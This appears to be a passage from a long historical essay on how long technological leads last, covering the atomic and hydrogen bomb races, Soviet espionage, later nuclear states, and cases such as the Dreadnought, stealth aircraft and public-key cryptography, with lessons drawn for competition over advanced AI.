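The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Physicists in several countries soon realized that each split might cause others in a chain reaction, which would make an enormously powerful bomb possible. By the end of April 1939, Germany had a secret uranium project. Fear of a German bomb was the original reason for the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs.

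In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) traces how that fear rose and faded. It peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German scientists knew whatever American scientists knew. This assumption also supported his case for speeding up his own programme. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and gave their project a low priority.

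The Allies learned this slowly:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, refused to treat that conclusion as final while any doubt remained.
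- In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
- In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.
- Groves was fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, after the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

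Historians still argue about how hard Germany tried to build an atomic bomb. Walker (2024), in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, holds that the Germans investigated both routes to a bomb and concluded in the winter of 1941–42 that they could not finish one in time to affect the war. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, because nobody there worked out how a bomb would function. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had worked this out in a few days in 1940. Popp and colleagues put the German budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, against nearly $2 billion for the American programme. They think Germany had a small chance of building a few bombs by 1944, but only with an all-out effort from about mid-1940. They and Walker agree that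 Germany made no such effort.

Compton's warning was reasonable in 1942, since the two countries had been at a similar stage until then. But the American programme did not slow down as the evidence changed. According to Wellerstein, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, once it was clear that there was no race. By then the programme had a huge workforce and momentum, and its purpose had shifted from deterring a German bomb to using one against Japan, which did not have the bomb either. In the game-theory models, a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race. This case shows that the race can continue after the belief has faded, because nobody can prove that a rival has no secret programme.

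Some of the best evidence was public. Peierls read German physics journals during the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme, since its physicists were still publishing on ordinary subjects. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, examined a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, but warned that it might be a deception.

### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

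After Hiroshima, American officials wanted to know how long their atomic monopoly would last. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts, and a talk he gave for the Carnegie Council quotes another, by the chemist Irving Langmuir. The right-hand column shows the date each forecast implies.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
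| Langmuir | Autumn 1945 | 2½ years | Spring 1948 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | Late 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Compton | 1948 | At least 4 years, possibly more than 20 | 1952 or later |
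| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | No earlier than mid-1950, probably mid-1953 | 1950 to 1953 |

Most of the forecasts gave dates that were too late, and the people with the most secret information tended to make the worst ones. Groves knew more about building atomic bombs than anyone else, yet by November 1945 he expected the American monopoly to last 15 years or more.

Gordin explains the disagreement mainly by what each forecaster thought was difficult. Physicists thought the secret of the bomb was its physics, which they considered fairly easy, and they had met the best Soviet physicists before the war. Groves, an engineer, thought the factories were the hard part and had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He had also secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, a reason for his forecast that he could not reveal. Other forecasters had interests to protect.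 The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, predicted an early Soviet bomb, and the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, predicted a late one.

Better spying might have helped, but the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union. President Truman had also abolished the wartime intelligence agency in September 1945, and the CIA did not exist until two years later. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson introduces a book by Vince Houghton, who argues that American intelligence did well against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and badly against the Soviet Union because nobody had such control. But the United States also had better access in Germany, where Allied troops could walk into the laboratories.

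Many forecasters predicted that the Soviets would have the bomb in five years, for different and sometimes contradictory reasons. Some said "five years" in 1945 and again in 1947 and 1949. They rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test, or a stockpile with bombers to carry it. Gordin sees the same vagueness in forecasts of AGI. He thinks AGI is harder to forecast, since the Americans were watching one rival and already knew exactly how to build a bomb.

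The physicists came closest, but partly by luck. Shortages of uranium and industrial capacity held the Soviet programme back, as Groves expected, but he did not expect Stalin to force a ruined country to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. The Soviet builders, by contrast, underestimated how long the work would take. The historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), says that their scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, originally promised bombs by 1947, two years before the test that shocked Washington.

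### What the spies supplied

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divides the work of building a bomb into insight, which a few talented people can supply suddenly, and grind, which takes money and labour. The bomb could be made from uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form suitable for a bomb, and separating it from the rest is extremely laborious. Once a country has enough uranium-235, the bomb is easy to design, because a gun can fire one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium, is much easier to purify. But a plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which precisely shaped explosives crush a ball of metal from all sides at once. Ord considers implosion one of the hardest technical steps.

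Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to industrial work. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium, took 60% of the budget, while all the scientific work took about 8%. The United States could afford to try every method at once. At its peak in 1944, the project used about 0.4% of the country's annual income, and its total cost equalled nine days of American war spending.

The insights took few resources by comparison, but every country missed some of them. For two years, until the British told them, American scientists didn't realize that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons to split its atoms. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down, so that they split more atoms and keep the chain reaction going. The Germans mismeasured the properties of graphite, ruled it out for this purpose, and had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. Soviet physicists considered only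 reactors with evenly mixed fuel, and wrongly concluded that no reactor could run on natural uranium. A few sentences from a better-informed colleague could have corrected any of these mistakes.

Soviet spies supplied this kind of help. In the autumn of 1941 they sent Moscow a summary of the British MAUD report, which found that a bomb was feasible. In March 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, an American colleague, both passed on the crucial fact that a plutonium bomb would need implosion. Fuchs also gave a detailed description of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it.

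But the Soviets could not simply follow instructions. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the programme, suspected that the material was a trap and had his scientists check it repeatedly, though few of them were allowed to see it. Gordin notes that the documents left out the size of the factories. He thinks that public sources, such as the official American history of the project, published six days after Hiroshima, mattered more than people usually assume. The second edition of that history left out a sentence about a problem that can shut down reactors, and the Soviets compared the two editions and learned that the problem was important.

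Spies could not supply the Soviet bomb project with uranium. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, describes the wartime project as slow and very short of uranium. In 1943 it had a couple of tonnes, while a graphite reactor needed about 50. After Germany's defeat, Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov said this saved a year on their first reactor. American troops had already removed 1,000 tons from territory that was about to pass to Soviet control. Most of the ore for the early programme came from mines in eastern Germany. In 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet programme, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

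The United States needed about three years from making the bomb a top priority to using it. The Soviet Union took four years to test one after Stalin's order of 20 August 1945, although it had the American design and knew that the bomb would work. Problems shut down its first plutonium-producing reactor for a year.

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites six months to two years for Fuchs's information alone, and the Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's view that stolen secrets saved months or even years. Without spies, the first Soviet test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, close to the date that Szilard, Bethe and Seitz predicted without allowing for spying. A perfectly secure Manhattan Project would have extended the American monopoly from four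 years to perhaps six.

### Four years without domination

The United States had only 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. All were unassembled, and a trained team needed about two days to put one together. Until 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry them, and those bombers would have needed bases near the Soviet Union to reach their targets.

A few dozen bombs were not enough to win a war either. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. They did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender. The country had just lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany and kept fighting. They also thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe. The United States had cut its own forces from 12 million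 to about 1.5 million by 1947, while the Soviet Union still had nearly 3 million troops.

Threats also worked badly. Stalin did not expect an attack, because the Americans were demobilizing and tired of war. He decided to build his own bomb as fast as possible and to show in the meantime that he would not be intimidated. Holloway quotes his remark that atomic bombs are meant to frighten people with "weak nerves". In 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly, Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

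Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but their government never adopted the idea. A major review of American strategy in April 1950 considered a surprise attack and rejected it, partly because it would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It is hard to say which reason mattered more. If the main obstacle was the weakness of the weapons, a more powerful technology could lead to a different result, but if it was American politics, the result depends on who wins the race.

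Diplomacy did not end the competition either. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have put uranium mining and all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and inspections afterwards, and it would not give up its veto over punishments for violators. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed.

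The monopoly may still have restrained Stalin somewhat. Gordin says there is a good deal of evidence, though not proof, that the Soviet test encouraged him to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The Soviets thought an American attack was possible. To deter one, they hinted in 1947 that they already had the bomb. When they did test a bomb, they kept quiet so that the Americans would not strike before the Soviet Union had built a stockpile. But American aircraft over the North Pacific detected dust from the explosion, and Truman announced it on 23 September 1949.

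The American lead in usable weapons lasted much longer than the monopoly. For most of the 1950s the Soviet stockpile was perhaps a tenth the size of the American. Holloway describes a later Russian study which found that the roughly 1,000 American bombs of 1953 would not have won a war, but that the roughly 5,000 weapons of 1957, many of them hydrogen bombs, could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. By then, however, the Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bombs. The United States therefore had enough weapons to be decisive only after its monopoly had ended and the Soviet Union could strike back.

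### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, which can release far more energy than fission alone. American scientists had discussed the idea since 1942, and most of those who advised the government opposed a crash programme. But the Soviet atomic test had increased political support for the bomb, and on 31 January 1950, five months after the test, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

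Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until Truman's announcement. Stalin then approved the programme within four weeks. The episode is an unusually clear example of an arms race, with each government acting on news of the other's progress. Gordin nevertheless thinks the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a hydrogen bomb even if the United States had held back.

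When Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, nobody knew how to build one. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate capsule of fusion fuel. A bomb with these two stages can be made almost arbitrarily powerful. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes the devices that followed.

| Test | Energy released, in tons of TNT | What the device was |
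|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1952 ("Mike") | More than 10 million | Two stages; weighed about 80 tons with its cooling equipment and was not a usable weapon |
| Soviet Union, August 1953 ("Layer Cake") | 400,000 | One stage, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel; weighed about 4.5 tons and fitted in an aircraft |
| Soviet Union, November 1955 | 1.6 million, deliberately half its full power | Two stages, in a case that an aircraft could carry |

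The length of a lead can depend on which version of a technology counts. The Soviet Union was nine months behind if the Layer Cake was a hydrogen bomb, and three years behind if only a two-stage device counts. American experts have usually insisted on two stages, because a Layer Cake small enough for a bomber could not be made much more powerful. Only about 20% of the Layer Cake's energy came from fusion, but the same was true of Mike. By one measure the Soviet Union was ahead in August 1953, since it had tested a fusion weapon that an aircraft could carry and the United States had not.

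Spying helped the Soviets less with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb. In 1948 Fuchs gave them an early American design that turned out not to work. They showed it to one group of physicists, but a different group, which included Andrei Sakharov and had not seen the design, invented the Layer Cake. Fuchs's reports also included his own earlier work on compression by radiation, and Teller and Bethe argued for years about whether it could have helped. Holloway thinks the Soviets found the two-stage design themselves, spurred on by powerful American tests in 1954. Wellerstein and Geist suspect that the Soviets' experience with the Layer Cake was essential.

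The gap was shorter than for the atomic bomb mainly because the Soviet Union already had mines, reactors, a weapons laboratory and people who had built a bomb. The Americans, meanwhile, had lost time on a design that did not work. A follower that already has the industry for one generation of a technology may be much closer behind in the next.

### Later nuclear states and countries that never built a bomb

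Ord lists the dates for the first five nuclear powers.

| Country | First atomic bomb | First hydrogen bomb | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 or 1955 | 4 or 6 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |

India followed with a test in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel probably had a bomb by the late 1960s but has never acknowledged one. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s and then dismantled them. The Soviet Union, the United States' strongest rival, caught up in four years, but North Korea, the tenth country to build a bomb, first tested one 61 years after the United States did, and most countries have never built one.

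Much of that delay was by choice. In their 1946 article, Bethe and Seitz named six countries that might build a bomb within about five years: the Soviet Union, France, China, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina. The first three built one, though France and China took much longer than five years. Sweden and Switzerland seriously studied the idea and dropped it, and Argentina never built a bomb. Canada had taken part in the Manhattan Project but did not build a bomb afterwards.

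Bombs were harder to build at first. In the 1940s few economies could have paid for uranium plants like those at Oak Ridge. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States developed centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently, using engineering that had existed all along. As the cost fell, politics became more important in limiting the spread of the bomb. American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Powerful states also pressed weaker ones to comply.

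The slow spread of the atomic bomb is weak evidence of how quickly countries copy a technology they want, because few countries needed a bomb and owning one earns no money. Advanced AI has obvious civilian uses, so governments are much less likely to turn it down.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The atomic bomb shows that being first to have a revolutionary weapon does not guarantee world domination, but a single case cannot show how often a first lead is decisive. Superintelligence might be more powerful than the bomb, easier to put to use, or in the hands of a more ruthless government. Atomic bombs also could not help the United States design better ones, whereas people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI would help design its successors and so extend the leader's advantage.

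Soviet spies stole ideas, but their country still had to do the work of building the bomb. Someone who steals a trained AI model also gets the result of the computation that produced it, needs only chips and electricity to run it, and can copy it for almost nothing. Ord estimates that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak in two months to two years. He concludes that research on making AI safe has to happen alongside its development, since the leader may not have enough of a lead to do it at the end. Soviet spies had unusual advantages, however, because their country was a wartime ally and many of their sources believed in communism.

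It is less clear which technology is easier to detect. A nuclear test in the atmosphere leaves dust that a rival can collect, whereas a company can test a new AI system without leaving any trace outside its own computers. Large data centres are conspicuous, though, and Katzke and Futerman think a national project to build superintelligence would be impossible to hide. The Manhattan Project is a reason to be cautious about that claim. It employed about half a million people over its lifetime, and Oak Ridge alone was using nearly 1% of American electricity by the end of the war. German intelligence apparently noticed none of this, although Soviet intelligence knew a great deal. Satellites would make such a failure less likely today, but they cannot show what a data centre is computing.

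The leader in AI has an advantage in materials that Groves only thought he had. His control of the world's known uranium slowed the Soviet Union but could not stop it, because uranium turned out to be common once people looked for it. Advanced chips have to be manufactured, and only a few companies make them, in factories that take years to build. But better methods can reduce the amount of hardware a follower needs, just as better bomb design reduced the need for nuclear material. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, while the Nagasaki bomb, which used implosion, needed only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

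## How long other secret and dual-use technologies stayed with their inventors

Other secret and dual-use inventions took from five months to more than thirty years to reach rivals. The table below gives the lag for eight of them. The cavity magnetron generates powerful, short-wavelength radio waves, which let a radar set fit inside an aircraft. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Differential cryptanalysis is a method of breaking ciphers.

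| Technology | First working version | First-copy lag | Fielding lag | Main channel of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* battleship | Britain, 1906 | 3 years (Germany) | Germany never matched Britain's numbers | A visible example, and industry that both countries had |
| Poison gas (chlorine) | Germany, April 1915 | 5 months (Britain) | 5 months | Use in battle |
| Cavity magnetron | Britain, February 1940 | 3 to 4 years (Germany) | About 4 years | Capture |
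| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | 15 months (United States) | None: the United States was 4 months ahead | Independent work |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, December 1977 | 32 years (Russia), 33 years (China) | About 34 years (China) | Spying, capture and long experiment |
| Satellite navigation (GPS) | United States, 1978 | Under 5 years (Soviet Union) | Under 1 year (Russia), 25 years (China) | Openly known science |
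| Public-key cryptography | Britain, November 1973 | Just over 3 years (American academics) | None: Britain did not use it | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 14 to 16 years (academics) | About 13 years | Independent discovery |

The missile race shows how far the first-copy lag and the fielding lag can differ. The Soviet R-7 flew in August 1957, and the American Atlas did not fly its full range until November 1958. But the R-7 was enormous and took most of a day to prepare for launch, so the Soviet Union built very few launch sites for it. The United States put its first Atlas missiles on duty in the autumn of 1959, a few months before the first R-7s.

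### Britain's battleship and Germany's answer

HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns instead of the few heavy and many lighter ones on older battleships, and its steam turbines made it faster. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) puts its firepower at two to three times that of an earlier battleship. *Dreadnought* made every existing battleship obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country.

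Germany was badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and by 1906 it had little more than a decade of experience building battleships. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral in charge of the navy, opposed more powerful ships because their cost might break up the political coalition that paid for the fleet. German shipyards had known about the idea of a battleship with only big guns since 1903 but kept drawing up obsolete designs until late 1905.

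Even so, Gilli and Gilli find that Germany copied the ship within three to five years and improved on parts of it. German industry already had most of the necessary skills. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour that protected a ship about as well as eight inches of an older British type, and German chemical companies supplied better propellants for the guns. A British company set up a turbine factory in Germany, and the German navy bought a British rangefinder to compare with its own. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

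Germany's lag was either just under three years or nearly six, depending on which ship counts as the copy. *Nassau*, the first German battleship with only big guns, entered service in October 1909 but had older piston engines instead of turbines. The first German battleship with turbines followed in 1912. Germany never caught up in numbers. At Jutland it had 16 battleships of the new kind and Britain had 28, so Britain's lead in shipbuilding lasted much longer than its lead in design.

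The basic idea was never a British secret. Japan had started building a battleship intended to have only big guns before Britain began *Dreadnought*, and the US Congress had already approved two. If Britain had held its design back, as Blanken proposes a leading navy should, it would have kept its large advantage in old battleships only a little longer, because Japan or the United States would soon have made them obsolete.

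### Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft has a shape and coating that send very little of a radar's signal back to the receiver. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) traces the American programme to 1974, when the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to cut by a factor of ten the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft. That distance is proportional to the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, so reducing the range from 200 miles to 20 required a cross-section 10,000 times smaller.

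They drew on two decades of research into how radar waves scatter, and on computers that could do the calculations for a whole aircraft. The resulting shape was too unstable for a pilot to control unaided, so a computer had to make constant small corrections. Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated designer, thought the aircraft would never fly.

Stealth aircraft were also very hard to build. On one, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch spoiled the stealth effect. Radar-absorbing coatings changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Westwick stresses that the two manufacturers, Lockheed and Northrop, put designers and production workers in the same building, so that a machinist could tell a designer when a part was impossible to make. A rival could not have gained this experience from blueprints alone.

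An American stealth prototype flew in December 1977, and the F-117 attack aircraft entered service in 1983. According to DARPA, Russia's stealth fighter first flew in 2010 and China's in 2011.

Difficulty explains only part of that delay. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had worked out some of the theory that the Americans used. According to War on the Rocks, his institute tried applying it to aircraft, but the Soviet military was not interested. The American work was unclassified until 1977. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia had little money for new aircraft. China started its stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Until then, the combat aircraft it had built were all based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

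Rivals also found ways to fight stealth aircraft before they could build their own, so the American monopoly on stealth lasted longer than its full benefit. In 1999 a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 with an old Soviet-made missile system. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* adds that by 2014 rivals' defences had largely offset the American advantage from stealth and precision weapons.

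### The case that modern weapons are harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue that countries copying a leader's weapons had an advantage around 1900 but have much less of one now. Many scholars believe that followers have an advantage because they can copy what works and skip the leader's mistakes. Gilli and Gilli think copying is cheaper and faster than inventing only if the follower can easily acquire the necessary industry and the leader's knowledge spreads easily, and that the growing complexity of weapons has made both harder.

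A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 uses 5.6 million. Each additional part can interfere with many others. Civilian industry is also less useful to a follower than it used to be. Rolls-Royce could switch from making cars to making excellent aircraft engines within a year during the First World War, but making a modern fighter engine requires tools and test equipment that no civilian company has.

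Knowledge spreads less easily because much of it is tacit. Engineers learn what works through years of tests and cannot write it all down, and each knows only a small part of the design. A spy or a defector can therefore supply only a fragment. Even the inventor can lose such knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the specialists had left.

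Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing Germany's response to *Dreadnought* with China's response to the F-22, an American stealth fighter.

| | Germany and *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Rival's version enters service | 1909 | 2017 (the J-20) |
| Rival's military spending | Doubled between 1890 and 1916 | Grew about tenfold between 1991 and 2017 |
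| Access to the leader's technology | Limited, and often unused | About 50 terabytes of stolen data, a crashed F-117 and extensive foreign help |
| Result, according to Gilli and Gilli | Equal or better in 3 to 5 years | Still inferior after 20 years |

China had more help and more money but did worse. It spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and an engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Three of the four J-20s at a 2018 air show had Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli also argue that copying saved China little money. They estimate the saving at 14% to 20% per aircraft, although the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, give 16% to 30%.

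The German and Chinese figures are not directly comparable because they start from different events. Germany's three to five years are counted from the appearance of *Dreadnought*, while China's twenty are counted from the start of its own programme. If both are measured from the leader's entry into service to the follower's, the lags are about 3 years for Germany and 12 for China. Modern weapons also take longer to develop in the first place. Britain designed and built *Dreadnought* in about two years, whereas the F-22 took about twenty, so China was faster than Germany relative to the time the original took. The evidence supports the claim that leads in complex weapons last more years than they used to, but it does not clearly show that copying has become harder relative to inventing.

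The two followers also had different starting points. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial and scientific countries, while China in the 1990s was still poor. Gilli and Gilli reply with the example of Japan, which was rich, technically advanced and an American partner. Its F-2 fighter, developed from the American F-16, was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much. The example is useful, but Japan could buy American aircraft and had no urgent need to match them. China has fitted Chinese engines to the J-20 and, by most estimates, built more of them than the United States built F-22s.

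### The case that copying has become easier

The opposing view is that globalization and hacking have made copying easier. Gilli and Gilli quote Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, who expect computers and software to spread faster than industrial technologies because they don't require huge factories. Michael Horowitz warns that military technology could become "lootable" as it draws more on the civilian economy. China-US Focus argues that imitation lets China produce new hardware faster and in larger quantities than the United States, though followers can also fail to catch up. Air University's *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* argues that unquestioned American military superiority over China is ending or has already ended.

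Both sides can be partly right because they measure different things. China may be unable to match the best American fighter but still able to threaten American ships and bases with missiles, which are simpler to build. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts the argument about the most advanced weapons but objects that missiles have spread widely. It also notes that *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, which would make the ship unusually easy to copy.

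### A secret that held and a lead that did not

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armies needed huge numbers of keys, which were expensive to distribute, but everyone thought sharing keys was unavoidable. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, changed his mind after reading a wartime American report on telephone security. The report described a system in which the receiver added noise to the line to drown out the speaker, and could then subtract the noise because he knew what he had added. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls lying in bed one night and working out within a few minutes that coded messages without a shared key were possible in theory. He wrote up the proof in January 1970 but could not find a practical method.

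Clifford Cocks found a method of non-secret encryption in 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. A colleague described the problem to him, and he solved it at home that evening. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) explains the method in about a page. The method relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

A toy version uses the primes 5 and 7. The receiver keeps them secret and announces their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, which is 18. The receiver divides 18⁵ by 7 and 18³ by 5, and gets a remainder of 2 both times. The only number below 35 that leaves both remainders is 2, the original message. The powers 5 and 3 come from a short calculation that requires the two primes. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, but real systems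 use numbers hundreds of digits long.

GCHQ shared the method only with allied agencies. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, along with a way of agreeing on a key. Malcolm Williamson had already found the same way of doing this at GCHQ. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described essentially the same method as Cocks, which became known as RSA, after their initials. GCHQ's work stayed secret until 1997.

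GCHQ's lead thus lasted little more than three years, although it kept its secret for 24. The lead ended without a spy or a leak, because computers were spreading, businesses needed to protect their data, and mathematicians outside government were looking at the same problem. GCHQ did not benefit from being first. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says that the agency considered using the method and correctly concluded that it was too demanding for the computers of the time. Online commerce later made the method very valuable, and the people who had published it got most of the credit.

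### A codebreaking method that stayed secret for longer

Differential cryptanalysis, from the same field and decade, stayed secret much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the official American standard for civilian use. Its designers knew that differential cryptanalysis was a powerful attack against ciphers of this type. The attacker has the target machine encode many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. The secret key changes both messages in a pair identically at each step, so its effect cancels out in the difference between them. Some output differences are then more common than others, and these patterns gradually reveal the key.

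*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that the team knew the method by 1974 and designed the cipher to resist it. IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, IBM had decided that explaining them would reveal the attack and weaken the United States' lead in codebreaking. Many outsiders wrongly suspected that the cipher had a hidden weakness.

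Some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis appeared in public in 1988, in an attack on a Japanese cipher called FEAL. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, then used the full method to break a shortened version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on the complete cipher was impractical because the target's own machine had to encode about 160 trillion messages or message pairs chosen by the attacker.

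It is unclear why this secret lasted about four times as long. One reason may be that many people wanted to solve the problem that public-key cryptography solved, while few outside intelligence agencies studied how to break ciphers in the 1970s. The most prominent public cipher was also protected against the attack, which may have made researchers who experimented on that cipher less likely to discover the attack by chance. A discovery can spread quickly once enough people have a reason to look for it and somewhere to test it.

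### How inventions reach rivals

On 22 April 1915, German troops released chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres. The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but the German command had treated the attack as a trial and had few reserves ready to advance. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, and British troops used it five months later, on 25 September. Mustard gas was much harder to make. Germany first used it in July 1917, France in June 1918 and Britain in September 1918. In both cases the Allies learned what to make by seeing Germany use it, but their chemical industries determined how soon they could make it.

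**Capture.** Britain's first cavity magnetron ran in February 1940. In February 1943, a British bomber carrying a radar set that used one crashed near Rotterdam. German engineers copied the device, but their version reached night fighters only in the last months of the war. Soviet engineers and the Japanese navy had each developed similar devices before 1940. Britain gained its advantage by mass-producing the magnetron with help from the United States, to which it gave the design in 1940.

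**Spying and suppliers.** These two channels often work together. Gilli and Gilli describe how a spy ring gave the Soviet Union details of the quiet propellers on American submarines, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company illegally sold the Soviet Union suitable tools. China has also relied heavily on foreign suppliers, for British engines in the 1970s, Israeli radar expertise in the 1980s and Russian fighters after the Cold War. In 2004 it broke a licensing agreement and began making its own version of a Russian fighter, but the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. In 2016 China bought 24 upgraded versions of that fighter from Russia.

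The principles of satellite navigation were public civilian science, so a rival mainly needed rockets, accurate clocks and money. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its own system in 1982, and both that system and the American GPS reached full strength in 1995. Russia then let most of its satellites fail without replacing them and did not restore the system until 2011. Most countries never built a system because the United States broadcasts the GPS signal for free. China built its own global system, completed in 2020, partly because it did not want its forces to depend on a signal the United States controls.

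Dual-use technology also spreads because its owners can gain by sharing it, as the American decision to share GPS illustrates. In the guest commentary in KatjaGrace's reading guide, Christiano notes that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, since the technology is worth more when more people use it. War can override this motive, because a sale might strengthen an enemy.

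### Bostrom's table and the missing cases

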